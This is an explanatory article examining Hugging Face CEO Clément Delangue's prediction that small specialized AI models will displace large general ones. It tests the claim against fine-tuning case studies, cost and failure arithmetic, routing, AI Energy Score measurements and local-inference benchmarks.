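# Clément Delangue's prediction that small specialized AI models will replace giant general ones

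## What Delangue predicts

Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, predicts that most organizations will use many small AI models, each adapted to a particular job, instead of sending all their work to a few giant general ones. He has said this publicly since at least 2024.

Delangue, who is French, turned down a job at Google after graduating in 2012 and joined Moodstocks, a Paris computer vision start-up, according to Sequoia Capital's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*. Hugging Face began around 2016 as a chatbot company. It changed course, he said on the podcast Relentless, in *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (2025), when Google published a language model, BERT, in a software framework that most researchers did not use. His co-founder Thomas Wolf spent a weekend converting it, and researchers then began adding their own models to the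 same collection. The website is now a public library of models and datasets, which Delangue described to TIME as a counterweight to the big technology companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when the chip maker agreed to buy the company. The $12.93 billion deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

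He stands to gain if he is right. On Relentless he said that he had set up the company so that it would do well if open models became popular. (Its backers have interests on both sides: Quartz listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among them in 2023.)

An AI model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. A large language model (LLM) is trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on LLMs. Frontier models are the most capable general models available at a given time. Their makers usually keep them on their own machines and sell access through an API, a connection through which customers send requests and receive answers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and local inference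 means doing so on the user's or organization's own hardware.

Few organizations train a model from scratch. In fine-tuning, a developer takes an existing model and trains it further on examples of the desired task. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Both methods can produce a specialized model, meaning one made for a single task or field, whatever its size. "Small" has no agreed cutoff, but a workable test is whether the model runs cheaply on one ordinary computer or a single server chip. The parameter count is an imperfect guide to that, because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for a given piece of text. Such a model needs a lot of memory but less computation than its size suggests.

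### His statements, by date

In his dated statements, Delangue argued for wider control of AI before he argued for small models. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023), prepared for a US House science committee hearing on 22 June 2023, does not discuss the size of models. In it, he complained that a few rich organizations dominated the field. He asked lawmakers to help many more people add to the "breadth of AI progress across useful applications", so that progress would not consist only of a select few making their models more capable.

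Later that year, he apparently held a press briefing with two colleagues on the past year in AI and what was coming next. The Information listed the successors to LLMs and the dispute between open and closed source among the highlights, which are close to his later prediction but not the same. He held that later view by 14 October 2024, when he appeared on ACQ2, a podcast from Acquired. In *Building the Open Source AI Revolution (with Hugging Face CEO, Clem Delangue)*, the hosts, Gilbert and Rosenthal (2024), introduced his view in their own words as contrarian: thousands of companies would build specialized models in-house, rather than everyone using the APIs of a handful of providers.

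The most useful example for testing the idea comes from an Axios event in New York on 18 November 2025. Axios' *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says* (2025) headlined a different forecast, about overvalued LLM companies, which Delangue narrowed in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble* (2026) to models sold through APIs. But he also foresaw a "multiplicity of models that are more customized, specialized", according to Gülen's *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year* (2025), which drew on TechCrunch's coverage. He gave the example of a bank's customer chatbot: "You don't need it to tell you about the meaning of life, right?" He said a smaller, specialized model would be cheaper and faster, and the bank might be able to run it on its own machines.

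He repeated the bank example on Relentless, in the interview published on 1 December 2025, and made the forecast much larger. There would be millions of specialized models, he said, and every organization would have its own, just as every organization writes its own code. (In the published transcript some of Delangue's lines appear under the interviewer's name, so the gist is safer than the exact words.)

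In a 2026 interview with the newsletter Turing Post, Delangue said that about 99% of AI workloads were API calls to massive proprietary models, probably because that was the easiest place to start. He gave no source for the 99%, and it seems more like a figure of speech than a measurement. He imagined a future in which a big proprietary API might handle 5% of a user's tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) and specialized or local models would handle the other 95%, though he offered this as a "maybe" and a hope.

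By 22 June 2026 he was describing a trend as well as a hope. In *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel* (2026), he said that Hugging Face was seeing more and more small, customized models on its platform. He called this a sample of the future because the platform attracts the most expert AI builders. That selection also limits its value as evidence, since people go to Hugging Face to download and adapt models, and a company content with an API has much less reason to use it. He concluded only that the next few months would show that a smaller, specialized model is "sometimes" the better option.

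In July 2026, Delangue described on Equity, TechCrunch's podcast, how companies change their use of AI as they grow. According to Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the episode, he said companies experiment with frontier APIs, then switch to open models once they reach production and their bills mount. He expected companies to keep using frontier models for experiments and high-value tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic to remain valuable. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a conversation from later that month, discusses routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model that can be expected to handle it. Routing gives the prediction a practical form, since an organization that routes its requests can use one big model alongside many small ones.

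None of these statements sets a deadline for the shift to small models. "Ultimately" is the word he used with Turing Post.

### Four claims

What Delangue presents as a single outlook contains at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Small models are good enough for most tasks.
2. They cost less, in money and in energy.
3. Most organizations will adopt them.
4. Control of AI will spread to many more hands as a result.

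Delangue has made two different claims about when a small model is good enough. On Relentless, he said that a small specialized model can be better than a large general one at its specific task because it is more focused. Speaking to Turing Post, he made the weaker claim that a local model need not match the accuracy of a proprietary one, because it saves money and keeps data private. A bank could accept lower accuracy for questions about opening hours but not for disputed payments. The error rate therefore matters less than the consequences of an error, which differ from task to task even inside one chatbot.

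Delangue said on Relentless that a product like ChatGPT does need a very large generalist model, because its users may ask it anything. He also said on Equity that frontier models would keep the high-value work, so his prediction covers most uses of AI but not the hardest ones. It would be weakened if ordinary office work turned out to need a frontier model, or if frontier models became so cheap that nobody bothered to look for a smaller one, but not if a frontier model solved a problem that no small model could.

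The bank example is about price and speed. The case for small models addresses electricity mainly through the AI Energy Score, a rating of models' power use that Hugging Face helped create. Delangue told Turing Post that local inference is "almost free" because most people already own the hardware. That claim leaves out labour, and the same page lists more engineering work as the drawback of open models. Pomel, an early investor in Hugging Face, raised a related problem at Datadog. By the time a company has customized a model, he said, a new commercial one has come out, and the company seems to have made little progress. Delangue answered that the move to software had been just as awkward for firms that did not consider themselves software companies, and that they learned.

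Delangue's claim about adoption rests mainly on a comparison with software. He reasons that a company that wants to compete in technology cannot outsource all of its software, and that AI is a new way of building software. He thinks a company that relies wholly on an API provider will pay whatever margin the provider chooses and may find the provider launching a competing product. But companies that write some of their own code still rent a great deal of software from others, usually for everything that does not set them apart. If AI follows the same pattern, many organizations will own a few specialized models and still send most of their requests to someone else's.

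The choice of measure also matters, because Delangue has spoken of thousands of companies, millions of models and 95% of tokens, and these can change independently. Hugging Face already hosts more than 3 million models, but a count in the millions proves little because organizations don't necessarily rely on the models that are uploaded. Share of tokens is a much better test of use, but frontier companies could handle 5% of the tokens and still collect far more than 5% of the money if customers pay the highest prices for those tokens.

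Of Delangue's claims, the one about control depends least on the others. He argues that compute, talent and money naturally concentrate in a few companies, and that sharing models openly works against this. The argument depends on sharing, and small size helps only by making a shared model affordable to run. A bank that replaced a giant model with a small one sold through the same provider's API would save money but remain just as dependent on that provider. Delangue also accepts that nobody can build competitive AI without an open model as a base, so organizations that build their own AI still rely on whoever publishes those base models.

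### Small, specialized, open-weight and local

Delangue often uses these four words as if they described one kind of model, and sometimes they do. For example, *ultrabert-380m-curation*, by the Hugging Face user davanstrien, is small (about 0.4 billion parameters), specialized for helping to curate datasets, and open-weight, so users can download it and run it locally.

Some models have only some of these properties. The Olmicro family, for example, is small and fully open but not specialized. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, announced five language models from the research institute Ai2, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They are base models, general predictors of text that researchers can study or adapt, so a bank would need to adapt one before using it as a customer chatbot.

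Open-weight models can also be very large. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Open-weight models also don't have to run locally. Plenty of companies rent access to them from hosting firms, some of which Hugging Face lists as partners on its platform. Specialized models need not be small either. Delangue's example at Datadog was Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which made its specialized model by further training Chinese open weights. The example supports his point about building on open models, but it isn't evidence that specialized models are small.

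When Delangue says that companies leave frontier APIs as their costs grow, he means that they move to open models, some of which may be nearly as large as the ones they left. Much of the growth he described at Datadog was in biology, chemistry, robotics and other fields outside text. His example was a model that analyzes a person's DNA on a laptop. That model is specialized and local, but few people would have given its job to a general chatbot, so its success does not show a small model replacing a giant one.

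## When a small specialized model can replace a large general one

Replacing a large general model with a small specialized one makes sense if the small model gets the task right often enough and the savings cover the cost of adapting it. A company can estimate whether a given task meets both conditions, and the answer varies a lot from task to task.

### How developers adapt a small model

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, describes how to replace a large model in an existing product with small ones. The developer records the product's requests to the large model and the answers, then removes personal data. They sort the requests into recurring tasks, such as extracting data from one type of document, and choose a small open-weight model for each task. Then they fine-tune each model on the recorded examples for its task.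 The paper's rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. Training a small model on the large model's own answers is called distillation. The developer should test each small model on new examples before deploying it, and retrain it as the requests change.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Most of a model's parameters are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then changes only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, less than 1% as many as W holds. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) points out that a hosting firm can load these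 added parameters onto a base model it already runs for other customers, so the developer doesn't have to rent a separate chip.

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) went through most of these steps in *DharmaOCR* and reported the results of each. They work for Dharma-AI, a Brazilian lab whose business is small specialized models, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their task was turning scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, into structured text. They gathered 39,680 pages, had three larger models transcribe them, and checked samples by hand. After fine-tuning their own models, they trained them again on pairs of good and bad transcriptions, mainly to stop them from repeating the same words until they hit the length limit. Finally, they stored the parameters at lower precision, which cut their larger model's cost per page by nearly 22%.

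They tested the models on 496 separate pages, with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output matched the correct text.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Full | 7 billion | 0.925 |
| DharmaOCR Lite | 3 billion | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, general, not fine-tuned | 7 billion | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 0.833 |
| olmOCR-2, the base of DharmaOCR Full | 7 billion | 0.823 |
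| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | undisclosed | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 0.750 |

This is good evidence that a 3-billion-parameter model can beat a frontier model of its day at a narrow task, but weaker evidence of how big the advantage is. Dharma assembled the test and chose the scoring method, although 413 of the pages came from existing public datasets. Part of the gap may come from formatting, which the small models had learned from thousands of training pages. A general 7-billion-parameter model also slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 without fine-tuning, which suggests that the test measures little of what makes frontier models expensive.

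The less successful runs are just as useful to a company that wants to copy the method. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on the best 7-billion-parameter model (0.926 against 0.928) but much worse on the best 3-billion-parameter one (0.810 against 0.917). The choice of base model mattered even more. A 3-billion-parameter model that already specialized in reading documents reached 0.921, while a general model with the same architecture reached only 0.793 after the same training. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 0.214 to 0.654 but still scored far below the others, so a company that started with it might have concluded that small models can't do the job.

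Some tasks need fewer examples. Cardoso and colleagues cite a comparison by Pecher, Srba and Bielikova in which small specialized models needed 100 labelled examples to match large general ones at sorting texts into categories.

Rosenblat's essay, which O'Reilly published, uses chess as its main example. ChatGPT became notorious for breaking the rules, while the chess program Stockfish, which runs on an ordinary computer, beats grandmasters. But Stockfish relies on a search algorithm and is not a language model, so it is better evidence for specialized software than for small language models. Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter chess model from scratch on a Mac mini, and it correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He did not run a large model on the same test, so the result doesn't show which is better.

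### Why a small model costs less to run

To produce one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter (each parameter it uses for that token). A model with 3 billion active parameters therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token, and one with 300 billion needs about 600 billion, or 100 times as many.

Prices need not follow that ratio, because they also cover memory, idle hardware, staff and profit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and operations. Cardoso and colleagues report that DharmaOCR Lite is about 52 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that they compared the cost of running their model with Anthropic's public price. The comparison also leaves out the labour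 of building the model.

That labour is a fixed cost, so the saving depends on volume. Suppose a company spends $60,000 a year on customizing and maintaining a small model. Each conversation costs $0.02 with a large model's API and $0.002 with the small model. (All of these figures are invented.) The company saves $0.018 per conversation, so it breaks even at:

$60,000 ÷ ($0.02 − $0.002) ≈ 3.3 million conversations a year

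That is about 9,100 conversations a day, which a large bank's customer chatbot might reach but a small firm's would not. If the large model's API price fell by half, to $0.01, the company would need 7.5 million conversations.

A company that buys its own chips also risks leaving them idle. *GPU Management*, an article from Dharma, notes that owned hardware costs nearly the same however much work it does, so idle chips can wipe out the savings. The Nvidia researchers concede that a specialized model, with only one kind of work to do, is harder to keep busy than a general model that handles requests from all of a provider's customers. They think the trend favours small models but say the question isn't settled.

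### Specialized but not small

A mixture-of-experts model can be small in computation but large in memory, because it computes with only its active parameters but has to hold all its parameters in memory. The table uses the two-operations rule and an assumed one byte of memory per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DharmaOCR Lite | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion | 3 GB |
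| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion | 118 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion | 284 GB |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion | 1,040 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 2,500 GB |

Laguna has 118 billion parameters, but it needs little enough computation, and just about little enough memory, to run on an expensive laptop. Tunguz (2026), in *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, used it to replace a 26-billion-parameter model that had been running his coding and email agent. The two models produced text at the same speed, but Laguna failed in 20.1% of its attempts to use other software, compared with 27.1% for the smaller model. Tunguz, a venture investor, was describing his own setup and not a controlled test, but he did find Laguna practical on a laptop.

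Composer 2, the coding model from Cursor that Delangue cites, is a large model. At one byte per parameter, it would take up most of the memory of a server with eight high-end chips. Its base is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor also went far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. One of its executives said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base.

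Specialization clearly helped Cursor's Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a test drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The base model scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public coding test, the gain was smaller, from 65.1 to 73.7, and both general models scored higher than Composer 2.

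Cursor has since moved towards even larger models. In June 2026, just after SpaceX announced it would buy the company for $60 billion, Cursor presented its own model, with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026).

### What a failure costs

A cheap model that fails more often can end up costing more, because somebody has to deal with the failures. The cheap model is the better choice if:

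cost of a failure < (difference in price per task) ÷ (difference in success rate)

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If Opus costs P per task, the two models cost the same overall when each failure costs (P − 0.1P) ÷ (0.85 − 0.65), or 4.5P. Assuming Opus costs $2 per task, Ergo is cheaper overall as long as a failure costs less than $9. At $60 an hour, $9 pays for nine minutes of a programmer's time, and finding a mistake in someone else's code can easily take longer.

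Ergo is cheap, but it is neither small nor specialized. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), and Amazon built it for a wide range of office and software work. The same calculation applies to any cheap model, but it has to be redone for each task. In Amazon's (2026) published results, Ergo beat Opus 5.5 by 74.2 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, so the cheaper model is the better choice there whatever a failure costs. On Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3 against 61.2 for Opus 5.5, which would lower the threshold to about 2.3P at the same price ratio.

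The price ratio varies too. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran both models on one real job, turning a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, so Opus was three to five times as expensive, rather than ten. With Amazon's success rates, the threshold would be between 3.3P and 4P.

### The case for small models, and the objections

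The Nvidia paper is about agents, programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps, often by operating other software. The paper argues that small models are powerful enough for most of these steps, better suited to them, and cheaper. An agent's developer writes long instructions that confine a general model to a narrow job, and so pays for abilities the agent never uses. Other software often has to read the output, so a strict format matters more than good conversation, and fine-tuning can train a small model to keep to one format. The agent also generates training data as it runs.

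The Nvidia paper cites results showing that small models are capable enough, such as those of xLAM-2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Many of the results come from the small models' developers, and the large models that the small ones beat are now well out of date. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, and promotes its Nemotron models and NeMo software in its summary of the paper. The argument about narrow, repeated steps doesn't depend on those results, though, and DharmaOCR is a more recent example that supports it.

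Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" means state of the art), doubts that narrow tasks are as narrow as they look. He says that sorting email and handling security alerts seem specialized, but people with more general experience do them better. He expects companies to use general models that keep getting cheaper. The Nvidia researchers argue instead that developers can break complex work into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little.

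That answer works for transcription, where each page has one correct text, but it is less convincing when a task unexpectedly requires judgment. In Bien's podcast job, Opus asked whether to leave a personal topic out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. Ergo is a general model, so this was not a test of specialization, but a score for accuracy or format would not have shown the difference. Specialized models can also fail when the material changes. On Dharma's test, every document-reading model without extra training for Brazilian Portuguese scored below Claude Opus 4.6, and one scored only 0.196.

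In the *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel*, Pomel objects that new commercial models overtake customized ones. This more or less happened to Cursor. Its customized model, Composer 2, beat Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own test in March 2026. By July, on a newer version of the test, Cursor listed its updated Composer 2.5 at 63.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5 at up to 72.9%. But Composer cost $0.55 per task, while Fable cost $18.02 at its highest-scoring setting. Of the eight model settings that scored higher than Composer, Fable 5 at medium effort offers the best trade-off, with 69.8% for $8.27 per task. If the scores are treated as success rates, Composer is still the better buy unless a failed task costs more than about $117.

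Cursor could afford to keep retraining, but most companies can't do so on that scale. They can at least keep their examples and tests, which make it cheaper to adapt the next base model or to check whether a new general model has made a specialized one unnecessary.

Frontier models also do the hardest work, such as finding new mathematical proofs, and Delangue's prediction leaves that work to them. There is no obvious way to fine-tune a small model to do it, because an unsolved problem has no worked solutions to train on.

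### Routing as a compromise

The Nvidia paper recommends routing requests between small and large models. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

Suppose a company sends every coding task to Ergo first and passes the 35% that fail to Opus. Based on the Ergo figures, the first attempts would cost 10% of what it costs to use Opus for everything, and the retries would cost another 35%, for a total of 45%. The success rate would be at least as high as that of Opus alone. These estimates assume a free and perfect check for failures, and that the tasks Ergo fails cost Opus no more than average. Automated tests come close to such a check for some code, but nothing similar exists for advice to a customer.

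When there is no reliable check on a small model's work, another part of the system has to detect when the model is failing, because small models are bad at detecting this themselves. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a frontier model for planning, supervision and difficult decisions and a cheaper model for the rest, according to AI Engineer's *The State of Model Routing* (2026), a panel of companies that build or sell model-routing systems. Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan said this cut the cost of frontier-level work by 40%. That is the company's own figure, and the saving is much smaller than the difference in price per token would suggest. Supervision uses up some of the savings because each model that reads a file adds a separate charge.

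A small model can also cost more per task than a large one, even if its tokens are cheaper. Alex Atallah of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, said on the same panel that Anthropic's large Opus model did about three times better than its small Haiku model on a coding test, at a tenth of the cost. He didn't give the model versions or the test method, so these figures are rough. He attributed the difference to the huge number of tokens a small model can use on an unfamiliar problem without making progress. He suggested using small models for jobs like distinguishing people's names from those of organizations.

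Companies may be able to save money without a smaller model. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared how Cursor's old and new teams of agents built a database program from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

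## Energy use and running models locally

A small model usually uses less electricity than a large one because it performs fewer operations per token, which also makes it cheaper to run. Delangue seems to have said little in public about energy use. He argues for small models on grounds of price, speed and control. When Hugging Face helped launch the AI Energy Score, the announcement from Salesforce (2025) quoted Sasha Luccioni, then Hugging Face's AI and climate lead, rather than Delangue.

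The energy argument comes mostly from Luccioni. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reported her view that many companies need only a small system tailored to one task, such as searching internal documents, and that running it on their own machines can save energy and protect their data. The evidence supports her case for small models but is much less favourable to running them locally, because a data center usually runs the same model more efficiently than a personal computer does.

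### The AI Energy Score

Salesforce, Hugging Face, the AI company Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University launched the score on 10 February 2025. It works like the energy label on a fridge. Its ten tasks are text generation, summarization, finding answers in a text, sorting texts into categories, comparing the meaning of sentences, image classification, object detection, speech recognition, image generation and image captioning.

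According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the team assembled 1,000 inputs for each task from three existing datasets. The team runs each model on them ten times on Nvidia H100 chips, one input at a time, while software records how much energy the chips use. The result is an average in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. A 50-watt bulb uses 50 watt-hours in an hour. The team also measures the energy used by the computer's main processor and memory, but the rating excludes it, along with the energy used for cooling and networking.

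Stone's *'AI Energy Score'*, written for BusinessGreen, reported that more than 200 models had AI Energy Score ratings at launch, but Salesforce gave 166, as did Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025). Salesforce and Hugging Face ran the launch, so 166 is the better figure.

The team assigns stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy use on a task into five equal bands. Models in the lowest band get five stars and those in the highest get one. For text generation, the team does this separately for three size classes. Because the bands are equal, one model with very high energy use can put nearly all the others in the five-star band. In text classification, 10 of the 13 models have five stars, although one of the ten uses about 19 times as much energy as the most efficient. The watt-hours are more informative than the stars, but neither measures the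 quality of the answers.

### Size and specialization

The AI Energy Score leaderboard lets readers compare the effects of size and specialization. T5 is a family of older Google models that handle several language tasks. The DistilBERT models in the table are about as big as the smallest T5, but their developers fine-tuned each one for a single task. The energy figures are in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

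| Model | Parameters | Sorting texts | Finding answers in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | about 66 million | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| T5-small | about 60 million | 2.22 | 20.64 |
| T5-11b | 11 billion | 27.79 | 178.13 |

T5-11b uses 12.5 times as much energy as T5-small to sort texts into categories. T5-small uses ten times as much as a DistilBERT model of about the same size for that task, and 86 times as much to find answers in a text. Much of the difference between T5-small and DistilBERT arises because T5 writes its answer one token at a time, while DistilBERT only picks a category or marks where the answer starts and ends.

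*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) found the same pattern before the score existed. It compared models fine-tuned for one task with general-purpose ones, measuring the energy used and carbon emitted over 1,000 inferences on standard datasets. The general-purpose generative models used orders of magnitude more energy on a variety of tasks, even when the researchers controlled for the number of parameters.

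This strongly supports using specialized models for jobs where answers take a fixed form, such as sorting a bank's incoming emails. It is less relevant to the bank's customer chatbot, which has to generate text.

For text generation, the leaderboard probably exaggerates the advantage of small models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters used 17 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts, while the 70-billion version used 1,720, about 100 times as much for about nine times the parameters. Yet Yi-1.5, with 34 billion parameters, used only 56. Most of the jump seems to come when a model no longer fits on one chip and must run on several. Commercial providers do this more efficiently, and they also save energy by processing many requests together. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini service at 0.24 watt-hours (Metz and Bass, 2025, *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*).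 That is 240 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts, about a seventh of the larger Llama's figure. But the prompts were different, and a median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use.

The score doesn't show how much energy Gemini uses, because the team can rate a closed model only if its maker takes part. The maker runs the test in a sealed software package, uploads the logs and vouches for them. Salesforce did this for its own models. The leaderboard has no ratings for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which Delangue expects small models to replace.

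### Reasoning models

In December 2025 the team added reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Metz and Bass reported that the team tested 40 open models and found that reasoning raised energy use 30-fold on average. An earlier version of their story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the increase as 100-fold, but the version published a day later gives 30-fold.

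The increase varied enormously between models, as these figures in watt-hours per 1,000 queries show.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | 18 | 12,791 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 14 billion | 18 | 9,462 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 50 | 7,627 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 5,313 (low setting) | 8,504 (high setting) |

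Hugging Face's own small model, SmolLM3, used about 700 times as much energy with reasoning as without it. With reasoning on, it also used more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with 40 times as many parameters. The energy for an answer is the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and reasoning models write far more tokens. A company that replaces a large model with a small one that reasons at length may use more electricity. Luccioni's advice to match the model to the task therefore has to cover the reasoning setting as well as the model's size.

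The project appears to have stalled since then. The team planned to update the leaderboard about every six months, but last did so in December 2025. Its two leaders, Luccioni and Salesforce's Boris Gamazaychikov, have left their employers to start a consultancy, the Sustainable AI Group, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. ML.ENERGY, a separate leaderboard described in University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026), is a better source for newer measurements. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a version in February 2026 with reasoning tasks and Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

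### What a model needs to run locally

Memory is usually the first obstacle to running a model on one's own computer. The amount needed is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.2

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter times 1.2, where the 1.2 is the AI Energy Score team's allowance for other software. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, gpt-oss-120b would need 120 billion × 2 × 1.2 = 288 GB. At half a byte, it needs 72 GB, which fits on an Apple desktop computer with 128 GB of memory but not on a laptop with 16 GB. The laptop could run a model with 8 billion parameters, which needs 4.8 GB at half a byte per parameter. Long documents and conversations take up extra memory.

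(The score's documentation contains an apparent slip here. It assumes two bytes per parameter but lists 20 billion parameters as the most that a 24 GB card can hold. By its own formula, the limit is 10 billion.)

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that each step down in precision reduced accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. They still recommend a larger model at low precision over a smaller one at high precision.

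People whose computers have enough memory to run a model can keep confidential text on their own machines, which matters to a hospital or a law firm. They can work offline, and no provider can raise the price or withdraw the model, which is part of Delangue's case for spreading control of AI. They also pay nothing per token, and Delangue's description of local inference as "almost free" is about right for the electricity. If a computer draws 100 watts and takes 30 seconds per answer, a thousand answers use 0.83 kilowatt-hours, which costs 14 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

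His claim that most people already own the hardware is true only for the smallest models. In 2026, demand from AI data centers has made extra memory scarce and more expensive. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that if memory prices keep rising, larger models could take longer to become practical on people's own machines.

### Can local models answer 71% of queries?

In June 2026, Delangue cited a Stanford study and said that a small local model, running for free, could answer 71% of people's daily queries to AI assistants, according to the summary of *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel and Hugging Face CEO*. The study is almost certainly *Intelligence per Watt*, in which the best local model succeeded 71.3% of the time.

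Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models on about a million queries. Almost all of the models use at most 20 billion parameters per token. Roughly half the queries were real prompts people sent to ChatGPT, most of the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and the remainder came from two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. Each query was a single request without a follow-up.

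On questions with a known answer, a local model succeeded if it gave that answer. On the ChatGPT prompts, another language model compared the local model's response with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the local model succeeded if its response won or tied. On these prompts, a local model could therefore succeed with a worse response than the best closed models would give, or with a wrong one if Qwen3-235B was also wrong.

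The best local model was gpt-oss-120b, with these results:

| Type of query | Number of queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts | 500,000 | 88.9% |
| Reasoning questions | 500,000 | 64.9% |
| Multiple choice, broad knowledge | 12,000 | 80.4% |
| Multiple choice, graduate level | 26,500 | 51.5% |

The unweighted average of the four rates is 71.4%, so the headline figure seems to give 26,500 graduate-level questions as much weight as half a million chat prompts. Weighting by the number of queries gives about 76%. Delangue was talking about everyday requests, and the rate for those is 89%, so by the study's rather generous standard he understated what the model could do.

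But he also called the model small, and gpt-oss-120b needs about 72 GB of memory. Qwen3-8B, which would fit on an ordinary laptop, averaged 57.5%, and Qwen3-4B averaged 49.6%. The researchers also reported 88.7%, but only by picking the best local model for each query after seeing the results. They tested general models without adapting them, so their results support local models but not specialized ones.

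The trend supports Delangue's prediction. The best local model reached 23.2% in 2023 and 48.7% in 2024. Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning problems, and local models still failed 95% of them. The main figures also exclude agents, which can fail at any step of a long task.

### Local chips use more energy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models on different chips. For the same work, Apple's M4 Max, a chip sold in personal computers, used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip. It used 6.5 to 7.4 times as much as a more specialized data-center chip from SambaNova.

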